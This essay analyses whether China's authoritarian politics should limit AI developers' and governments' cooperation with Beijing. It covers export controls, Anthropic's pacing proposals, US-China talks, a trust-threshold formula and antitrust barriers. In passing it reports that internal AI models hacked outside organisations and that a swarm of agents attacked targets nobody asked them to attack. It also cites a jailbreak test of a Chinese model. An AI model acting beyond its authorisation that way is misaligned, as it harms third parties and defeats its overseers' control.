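# Should Objections to China's Political System Limit AI Developers' Willingness to Cooperate with It?

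## The dispute over cooperating with China on AI

The most capable AI models come almost entirely from companies in the United States and China. Anthropic, a leading American developer, describes China's government as authoritarian and dangerous, and urges the US government to adopt measures that would slow Chinese AI. It also holds that some of AI's dangers call for working with China. Critics call this inconsistent, or a double standard. Defenders answer that how a state governs itself affects whether others can trust its promises. Cooperation here means any arrangement in which each side does something for a shared aim, from exchanging safety findings to accepting a binding limit on development.

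### AI developers, chips and shared risks

AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general models. The best-known developers competing with China are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Developers train a model by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times on specialised chips, then sell access to it as an assistant or as an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes such a system as grown more than designed and concedes that its developers cannot fully explain its overall behaviour.

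Washington's strongest leverage over Chinese AI is its control of chips. Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or related technology to another country. The United States first imposed sweeping controls on China's AI industry in October 2022, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history of the policy. The controls ban sales of the best AI chips and the most advanced machines for making them, but US export law doesn't cover remote access, so Chinese companies can legally rent the chips abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese developers also use smuggled chips and practise distillation, which means training a model on the harvested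 outputs of a stronger one. The hardware gap is still wide. By one estimate that Anthropic quotes, the Chinese firm Huawei will produce 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

Some of the risks cross borders because software does. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked outside organisations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Borders would not contain such a botnet or an engineered pathogen, which Pachocki lists among the dangers that AI might enable. Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which anyone anywhere can download and strip of safeguards.

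Beijing has selfish reasons to worry too. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, points out that a rogue AI causing chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The report adds that the party probably expects such a system to come from an American company in a hurry, since it believes it has China's own developers under control.

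### Anthropic's position

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China and a debate in Congress over chip controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026) noted. The central claim of *2028* is that democracies must lead in AI. It argues that whoever builds the strongest systems will shape the rules and norms around them, and that AI could remove a limit on repression, because authoritarian rule has always needed people to do the watching and enforcing. It also makes a military argument based on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities by itself and chain them into attacks. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it.

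Anthropic's remaining argument is about safety. When two countries are nearly level in AI, it reasons, companies in both feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments put off regulation for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead would relieve that pressure. Anthropic therefore wants the US government to close the renting loophole and act against smuggling and distillation, so that a lead of several months grows to 12 to 24 months by 2028. Chhabra (2025) had already made much the same case for the company to the Senate in December 2025, testifying that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

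In *2028*, Anthropic supports safety dialogue "with AI experts in China, when possible", which is much less than an agreement between governments. It thinks such engagement is most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, because the lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, expects something closer to the opposite. He argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its time to act is running out, and cites a 2025 warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the lead became durable. Both views are guesses about how Beijing would react, since nobody has yet negotiated from a two-year lead in AI.

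Amodei's view of slowing down changed during 2026. In January he thought it basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on regardless, as Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls. By September he was arguing for it. Amodei gives two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

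1. Embedded evaluators. Each developer gives outside inspectors the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. Democratic coordination. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

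Steps two and three both point towards pacing, the field's term for limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

Amodei wants the American slowdown "limited by the lead" that US companies hold over authoritarian regimes. He argues, as quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), that if they slow by more than this, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He warns that those projects would then run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they came through safely, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. To protect the lead, he would ban sales to China of AI chips and the equipment to make them, crack down on unauthorised distillation and tighten security at AI companies. Shultz, who is hostile to Amodei's essay, thinks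 the founder of a technology company should not make such recommendations.

Under this condition, the democracies can slow down only for as long as their lead lasts. In May, Anthropic estimated that lead at several months at least, and warned that such estimates are uncertain. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, spent on safety research before models reach critical levels of capability, would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The lead may not last that long. To gain the time, either the democracies have to extend their lead, which is the purpose of the export controls, or China has to slow down as well, which is the purpose of global coordination. Amodei wants both, and much of the dispute is about whether pursuing one makes the other less likely.

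Amodei has also said little about what China might agree to. In a CBS interview that Shultz reports, he called his position on China hawkish and named one treaty that he thought the two countries could probably sign, a ban on using AI to produce biological weapons. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated global coordination as American pursuit of safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and applauded the White House for setting up an incident hotline with Beijing. He also called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. A month later he was willing to support one, but only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. This wording is softer than November's, but his position may be the same if he thinks China is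 unlikely to meet the condition.

### What other developers say

OpenAI's leaders have asked for international coordination in more general terms. Pachocki, writing six days before Amodei, wants it to become "a top priority for governments around the world". He hopes that developers will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could then enforce. He never names China, and his argument does not depend on how a state governs itself. He avoids Amodei's difficulty only by leaving open what OpenAI would do if China declined. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. The proposal included the China condition, but their approval does not show that they share Amodei's reasons for it.

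Shultz writes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, joined the conversation among the heads of these companies that followed the essay. Google has also condemned distillation by Chinese companies, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither that nor Hassabis's participation amounts to a policy on dealing with Beijing.

The Chinese remarks that Anthropic collects are about chips. Executives at leading Chinese developers worry that a shortage of computing power, which they blame on export controls, will leave them further behind. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic quotes these executives because their remarks support its case that the controls work. The executives want to buy chips from America, which is commerce and not yet cooperation on safety. Anthropic also reports growing concern about safety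 among researchers at Chinese developers, but says the developers have done little in response. In 2025, only 3 of 13 top developers had published any safety evaluation results. In a US government test, DeepSeek's model R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

### Where the governments stand

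On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His remark has framed much of the argument since. The Center for American Progress saw two possible readings of it. Chinese unwillingness might be the real obstacle, in which case Chinese cooperation could change the American position, or Washington might decline to slow down whatever China did.

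Beijing signaled guarded openness before the talks. At the launch of a new World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi Jinping called for AI to always remain under human control. In a post that many observers took as a statement of China's terms, the state broadcaster CCTV asked the two sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. CCTV also attacked Anthropic by name and demanded that Washington show that its rules bind its own companies first.

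American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations that month. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a bilateral channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for advanced AI.

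In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

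When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This conflicts with the view that America is willing to cooperate and China is not, although a leader can call for coordination without giving anything up until someone proposes terms. Ng (2026) reported from the summit in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but none of these steps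 limits how fast either country develops AI.

### Three questions in one quarrel

People who argue about all this tend to slide between three questions, and an answer to one seldom settles another.

One question in the dispute is whether China's critics are consistent. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, objects that Amodei wants China at the negotiating table but calls it authoritarian and a grave danger in the same essay. If the objection is right, Amodei has reason to change his language or his policy, but it would not show whether Beijing keeps its agreements.

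Whether others can rely on China's promises depends on China and on what outsiders could check. Bessent's remark does not address this, because he predicted that China would refuse to pause, whereas the worry about reliability is that China would agree and then cheat in secret. Amodei's September essay mentions the challenge of verifying compliance, but most of Anthropic's objections to the Communist Party concern what the party would do with a lead in AI. Those objections are a reason to want some limit on China, and an agreement that both sides kept would be one way to get it. The Center for American Progress argues that talks do not require mutual trust, as long as each government understands what it stands to lose.

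Another question is whether it is morally right to work with a repressive government, even one that can be relied on. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition and mass collection of biometric data against ethnic minorities. A government could fully honour an agreement on AI while continuing these practices. If foreign developers taught it to make its AI systems more dependable, its surveillance might also work better.

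## Kinds of cooperation and who can offer them

A developer cooperates with China in a small way when it publishes a safety paper that Chinese engineers can read. A government also cooperates when it agrees with Beijing to slow AI development. A dishonest partner could do almost nothing harmful with the paper but could exploit the slowdown a great deal, so any question about whether China can be trusted should specify the kind of cooperation.

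*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into coordination, where the parties pursue a common goal separately, and collaboration, where they work together. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU coordinated when they signed a statement on AI in Seoul, while the American and British government safety institutes collaborated when they jointly tested a model. Coordination can be riskier than collaboration. A pacing agreement, under which each side holds back, involves no joint work but leaves an honest party more exposed than most joint projects would.

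### From research papers to chip sales

A more useful ordering starts with what a dishonest partner could abuse least and ends with what it could abuse most:

1. Publishing safety research. Everyone gets the same paper, so there is no promise to break. The danger is that a safety technique may also make models more capable. Bucknall's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
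2. Unofficial expert dialogues, which diplomats call Track II. A participant could fish for secrets or recite an official line, but nobody in the room can commit a government.
3. An incident hotline. The partner could hide its own accidents or send a false alarm. The other side would then know little less than it would have known without the hotline.
4. Joint testing. Evaluators from both countries probe a model for dangerous abilities. A dishonest tester could pick up techniques for getting the most out of a model, or specialist knowledge about pathogens and cyberattacks.
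5. Shared safety methods. One side hands over working tools that it has not published, and the partner could use them to strengthen its own models or its surveillance.
6. A joint laboratory. The partner could carry everything the laboratory learns into a secret project of its own.
7. A pacing agreement. The partner could keep going in secret while the other side slows down, and might gain a lead that is hard to reverse.
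8. The sale of chips or model access. The buyer could train rival or military systems. A seller can cut off access to a model, but it can't recall chips.

The middle of this list is debatable, and Bucknall and colleagues add most there. They asked how sharing technical safety work with a rival might harm the country that shared it. They considered four areas of work: verification research, which develops ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a training run used; protocols, which are written best practices; infrastructure, which means shared software or computing clusters; and evaluations, which test what models can do.

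| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

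The paper rates protocols as the safest area for cooperation because they consist mostly of what both sides already know. By that reasoning, sharing a safety method that is only a written procedure would be among the safest projects, and safer than joint testing. In verification research, a rival that helps build the checking tools could hide a backdoor in them and later use it to fake compliance. The paper recommends developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Its ratings are expert judgments about risk, and it deliberately leaves the benefits for others to study, so it can't show by itself which projects are worthwhile.

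Much of the cooperation near the top of the list already happens. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China has been the Americans' largest source of foreign co-authors since 2017, when it overtook Britain. Even so, a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

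### What the two countries could discuss

Governments can hold more useful talks if they know which problems both sides already recognise. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws on 44 policy and corporate documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, all read in their original languages. It uses 430 passages from them on risks and their governance to grade how far the two countries agree on each topic.

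In the study, agreement was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and users being told too little about how a system works. It was also strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting a wide range of interested groups. It was moderate on topics including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model testing and watermarking. It was weak on privacy, liability and input controls (restrictions on data or on computing power, including chips).

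Moderate agreement can hide a real difference. Documents from both countries mention chemical weapons, but a Chinese state-linked think tank's safety benchmark classifies hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, while President Biden's 2023 executive order focused on how much AI would help someone make weapons. The two governments could agree to test for chemical risks but run quite different tests.

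Siddiqui and colleagues would have governments discuss tests for security-relevant abilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state groups. Standards bodies would work on reliability and robustness, and industry associations on watermarking. Unofficial dialogues would cover less settled ideas, such as registering models above a threshold of computing power. The exchange on testing that Bessent expected in November 2026 fits the role they give governments.

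The study relies heavily on Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded, and its documents date from April 2024 or earlier. Shared wording in policy papers is also weak evidence of what either country does in practice. The study is meant only as a guide to where talks might start, not as a forecast of agreement.

### How much trust each kind needs

Suppose an honest partner would bring a gain G and a cheating one a loss L, both measured against having no agreement. If the partner is honest with probability p, the expected value of the agreement is pG − (1 − p)L. The agreement pays when that figure is above zero, which means when pG > (1 − p)L. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(G + L) > L, and so:

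p > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even level of trust. Two invented cases show how much it can vary. If a hotline has G = 2 and L = 0.1, the break-even level is 0.1/2.1, or about 5%. If a pacing agreement has G = 10 and L = 30, it is 30/40, or 75%. On these numbers, an American official who thought Beijing was 40% likely to keep its word should accept the hotline and refuse the pacing agreement.

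Distrust of a government can therefore rule out one kind of cooperation without ruling out another. Singer (2026) reaches a similar view by considering the politics in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*. He thinks the American debate is stuck between people who want full treaties and people who expect nothing from dialogue unless China is desperate, and argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus. That is plausible for hotlines and protocols, where the threshold is low, but much less plausible for pacing unless inspection lowers L.

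Some arrangements depend very little on the other side's honesty. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Securing Soviet weapons in this way would make Americans safer whatever Moscow's intentions, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. L was therefore close to zero, and sharing the designs made sense at almost any value of p.

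The numbers are most contested for pacing. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) adds that each side needs "sufficient confidence that the other is also constrained". The formula puts a number on "sufficient", but that number depends on what would happen without an agreement. If the alternative is a race that could itself end in disaster, honest pacing is worth more, and being cheated does less additional harm because some of the damage would have happened anyway. If the invented figures are changed to G = 20 and L = 20, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. Two people who agree about Beijing's honesty can therefore still disagree about the deal if they have different views of the race.

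The formula also makes ambitious deals look better than they are, because it treats p as fixed for a given partner, when the temptation to cheat grows with the potential gain. Beijing would gain little by lying on a hotline, but it might gain a great deal by secretly outrunning a rival that had agreed to pace its development. The same government may therefore deserve less trust on pacing than on a hotline, even though pacing requires more trust.

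Chip sales fit the formula badly for a different reason. Anthropic objects in *2028* to an authoritarian triumph "on the back of American compute", and a Chinese company could help bring that about without breaking any promise, by using the chips it had bought. If Anthropic is right, G is negative, and no amount of trust would make the sale worthwhile. An exporter who thinks the trade is good for America will consider G positive. They disagree about the effects of Chinese progress, so better evidence of Chinese honesty wouldn't settle the dispute.

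Beijing must also estimate G, L and p, with Washington as the possible cheat. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. For China, the G of such a deal may be zero or negative, even if the Americans are honest. This is a problem for Amodei's plan to slow down only as far as the American lead allows, if he expects China to slow down too while that lead stays in place. Salib thinks Washington should be ready to threaten to sharply restrict trade. The threat would make having no agreement worse for China, and so make the agreement better by comparison.

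A joint laboratory would offer China more. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose merging a leading developer from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory, each country would get its own version of the model, and they would split the computing power for running it roughly equally. The aim is to make the laboratory the best in the world, so that nobody's secret model could beat it. They argue that simply promising to share models would fail because either side could keep a better one secret. They also reject nuclear-style disarmament because a country that gave up powerful AI would lose its medical and economic benefits.

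This only partly solves the problem. Each government would still have to know that the laboratory was ahead of anything the other was hiding, and a government that cheated could start its hidden project with everything the laboratory had discovered. The proposal is also partly meant to help China catch up, which for Anthropic would be a reason to reject it.

### What a company can do without a government

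A company can publish safety research right away and send its scientists to meet Chinese colleagues. They would find people willing to debate. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) report in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that Chinese technology and policy circles have met calls for a slowdown with scepticism rather than rejection, although officials have pushed back.

Companies once cooperated much more on their own. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI worldwide. According to Brookings' *Can democracies cooperate with China on AI research?*, researchers, universities and companies shaped these ties for most of two decades while policymakers largely ignored them. Governments began to examine the ties more closely as Chinese AI improved and evidence grew that it was being used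 to monitor the Uyghurs.

The law now limits what a company can offer. Anyone sharing technology has to check it against the US Commerce Department's list of controlled items and their partners against sanctions lists, and a joint venture may also have to pass an investment review. These rules could apply to joint testing or the transfer of unpublished methods, depending on what is shared. Companies have had more freedom to cooperate on standards. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese entities on technical standards.

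AI developers have less control over chip sales. Developers such as Anthropic buy chips, and Washington decides whether chipmakers can sell them to China. The Cairo Review traces the present controls to American policymakers, who came to believe that governments can steer AI by restricting hardware and that the United States should exploit technologies its rivals depend on. Anthropic can lobby for such controls, but it has more say over access to its own models, since it can turn customers away.

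A pacing agreement among companies may violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In September, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". Within a week of his essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs claim the alleged agreement could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

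Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, but they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

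Washington has given the companies little encouragement. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

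The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for everything they want to do. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert, citing a Supreme Court ruling on professional engineers, doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety against lost competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. On these views, common testing standards look fairly safe from antitrust challenges, but an agreed speed limit is still at risk of one.

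Adding a Chinese developer would not remove the antitrust problem, since the Sherman Act also covers commerce with foreign nations. A pact between Anthropic and DeepSeek also could not bind the Chinese army or any other developer. An agreement that restrained both countries would have to come from their governments, as would Salib's trade threat.

### Chief executives and foreign policy

Shultz thinks it is wrong for a company founder to make diplomatic recommendations, and worse when they inflame relations with China, the country whose help the United States most needs on AI safety. He would rather keep every AI executive away from summits, but he preferred Altman to Amodei. Altman was reportedly due to attend the September state dinner for Xi.

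This complaint is too strict as a rule about who may speak. Journalists and think tanks often recommend China policies, and officials can ignore Amodei's advice as they ignore theirs. The complaint is stronger where companies can act on their own recommendations. If a few executives agreed on how fast AI should advance and how much of a lead over China to keep, their decision would have large consequences for foreign policy, and voters could not remove them for getting it wrong.

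The usual reply is that these executives know things governments don't. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI's capabilities. Brookings warns that governments that leave companies and laboratories out of their assessments may misjudge the risks and benefits of working with China. An official deciding whether to share a testing method needs to know whether it would also strengthen a Chinese model, and the person who can explain that probably works at a developer.

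This knowledge covers only part of the calculation, however. Developers can help estimate G and L because they know what their models can do and how quickly a rival could exploit a pause, though how bad it would be for China to lead is partly a political judgment. But developers have no special insight into p, the chance that Beijing would keep its word, or into how it would respond to tighter export controls. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei on this point, arguing that he understands the risks of his product but ignores the security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to defend itself look like aggression to another and set off an arms race. Anthropic's technical evidence therefore deserves more weight in Washington than its predictions about the Communist Party.

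Governments could also acquire much of the knowledge themselves. Amodei's proposed evaluators, embedded in AI companies, would help if they reported to officials as well as to the public. Karpf doubts that a voluntary version would work. He argues that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in the banks, while evaluators who work beside far better-paid staff at an AI company will eventually apply for jobs there. If he is right, the US government needs its own inspectors before it can judge what the companies tell it about the risks of slowing down or of working with China.

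## The charge of inconsistency

Amodei published his September essay on a Saturday. By Monday, China's commerce ministry had called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Stan remarks that the ministry reacted to one executive's blog post as if the White House had issued it.

The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, asked three Chinese researchers about the essay. One, the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang, called Amodei's argument "biased and contradictory", according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang said Amodei accepts that a worldwide slowdown would need Chinese cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models while "explicitly seeking to widen the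 US technological lead over China". The other two mostly questioned Anthropic's commercial motives.

Xiang describes the essay accurately. Amodei hopes his measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period when he thinks AI will matter most in geopolitics. But critics who call this inconsistent may mean any of three things, each of which depends on different evidence. They may mean that the two aims contradict each other, that Anthropic faults Chinese safety work while blocking help that would improve it, or that its language drives away a partner it needs.

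### Cooperating with a rival while holding it back

Xiang's own argument goes roughly like this:

1. Amodei wants China to help slow AI worldwide.
2. He also wants the United States to hold Chinese AI back and widen its lead.
3. Nobody can coherently want to cooperate with a country and hold it back.
4. Amodei's position is therefore contradictory.

Premise 3 is false. Two aims contradict each other only if nobody could achieve both, and China could still agree to slow AI development while short of advanced chips. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in the 1970s while competing almost everywhere else.

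Bauschard accuses Amodei of a deeper contradiction. He says Amodei expects AI to escape human control when he writes about safety, but assumes it will obey the state that owns it when he writes about China. The passage Bauschard quotes doesn't support this. It allows that AI in China could either obey the state or escape its control, and a person can fear both without knowing which would happen.

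A change of mind isn't a contradiction either. According to The Cairo Review, Amodei warned in 2017 that an AI race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Anthropic still thinks close races are dangerous, but it now wants to escape this one by getting further ahead. However, a long lead relieves the pressure only on the leader. Chinese developers two years behind would have as much reason as ever to skip tests, and Anthropic already considers their testing weak.

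People can also be practically inconsistent, pursuing an aim while acting in ways that defeat it. A man who asks his neighbour to share the cost of a wall and sues him over a hedge in the same week hasn't contradicted himself, but he may end up paying for the wall alone. For Xiang's argument to work, premise 3 would have to be that holding China back makes Beijing less willing to slow down, and that this outweighs any leverage Washington gains. This is a prediction about Beijing, which logic can't settle.

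### Whether a lead brings better terms

Anthropic predicts the opposite. Its *2028* calls a lead "a fundamental prerequisite" for democracies to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. But it spends only two sentences on how a lead would help safety talks, and gives no example of a negotiation where a lead had that effect. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, accuses the company of unfounded confidence in its own assertions, and on this point the accusation is fair.

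Still, a reasonable argument supports Anthropic's view. A government signs an agreement when signing looks better than not signing. If Beijing expected to fall two years behind without a deal, a deal that kept it one year behind might look attractive. A lead also gives Washington something to offer, since a country well ahead can slow down and still be first.

A restriction gives Beijing no reason to change its behavior if it stays in force whatever Beijing does. Amodei wants to seek coordination and keep the export controls, so his plan does not offer to lift them in exchange for an agreement. Salib's proposed trade threat is better leverage, because Washington could withhold the punishment if Beijing signed. Amodei also promises that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which is unlikely to appeal to Beijing. He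 could reply that the controls are there to gain time. They may do that well, but gaining time is a different justification from leverage.

Being behind may also make Chinese developers worry less about the dangers that an agreement would address. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. Thorbecke (2026) quotes him in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* and adds that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. A wider gap would probably strengthen both impressions.

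Holding China back can also worsen the security dilemma. States have no higher authority to protect them, they can't be sure of each other's intentions, and much of what they acquire for defence would also help them attack. When one state arms out of fear, its neighbour can't tell that fear is the motive, so it arms too.

AI fits this pattern because the same model can be used for both defense and attack. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. It also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, in response to the model, that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic takes the remark as a sign that Washington should act quickly to secure its lead, but a Chinese official could take it as a reason for Beijing to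 hurry to catch up.

The security dilemma assumes that both states mainly want to be safe. If Beijing wants dominance for its own sake, American restraint won't calm it. Anthropic thinks the Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, but a frightened government would also want to lead, so this ambition is consistent with either motive.

A very large lead could also provoke the early strike that Bauschard fears, because China could see it as "a closing window". The Cairo Review's essay notes that Taiwan makes the advanced chips American companies rely on, and that either government might consider a cyberattack or physical strike on the other's data centres. Each government's beliefs about the other's progress could matter more than who was really ahead.

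A lead can push Beijing towards a deal only if Beijing fears what will happen without one, and the same fear might make it strike. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in. A few months' advantage on benchmarks would not frighten Beijing into concessions, while an ability to disable Chinese weapons could lead to either a treaty or a war. Beijing would be more likely to choose the treaty if it could accept the terms, and it probably could not accept permanent second place.

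The evidence so far is thin and mixed. By May 2025, according to The Cairo Review, China had retaliated against American controls with bans on critical minerals and rare earths. The Soviet Union agreed to limit its missiles only after it had caught up in numbers. But Beijing accepted an incident channel and a dialogue on AI in September 2026, while the chip controls were still in force. Containment hasn't stopped China from making small concessions. A pacing agreement would require much larger ones, and for that kind of agreement the charge of practical inconsistency is probably right unless Washington is willing to trade away some of the controls.

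### Pausing first

Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that people in the AI industry often tell him America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. Many of them, he adds, begin by saying that they are not China experts. The weak step in their argument is the claim that China won't slow down, because Beijing's decision may depend on what America does first.

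In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a way to test that step. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to agree an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and only then try to slow China down. Amodei wants to hold China back from the start, so he and Lifland disagree mainly about the order of the steps.

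Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead. He therefore thinks a slowdown that stops when the lead runs out will stop too early, however tightly Washington controls its chips. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, a longer lead might be enough, and he needs China's agreement less.

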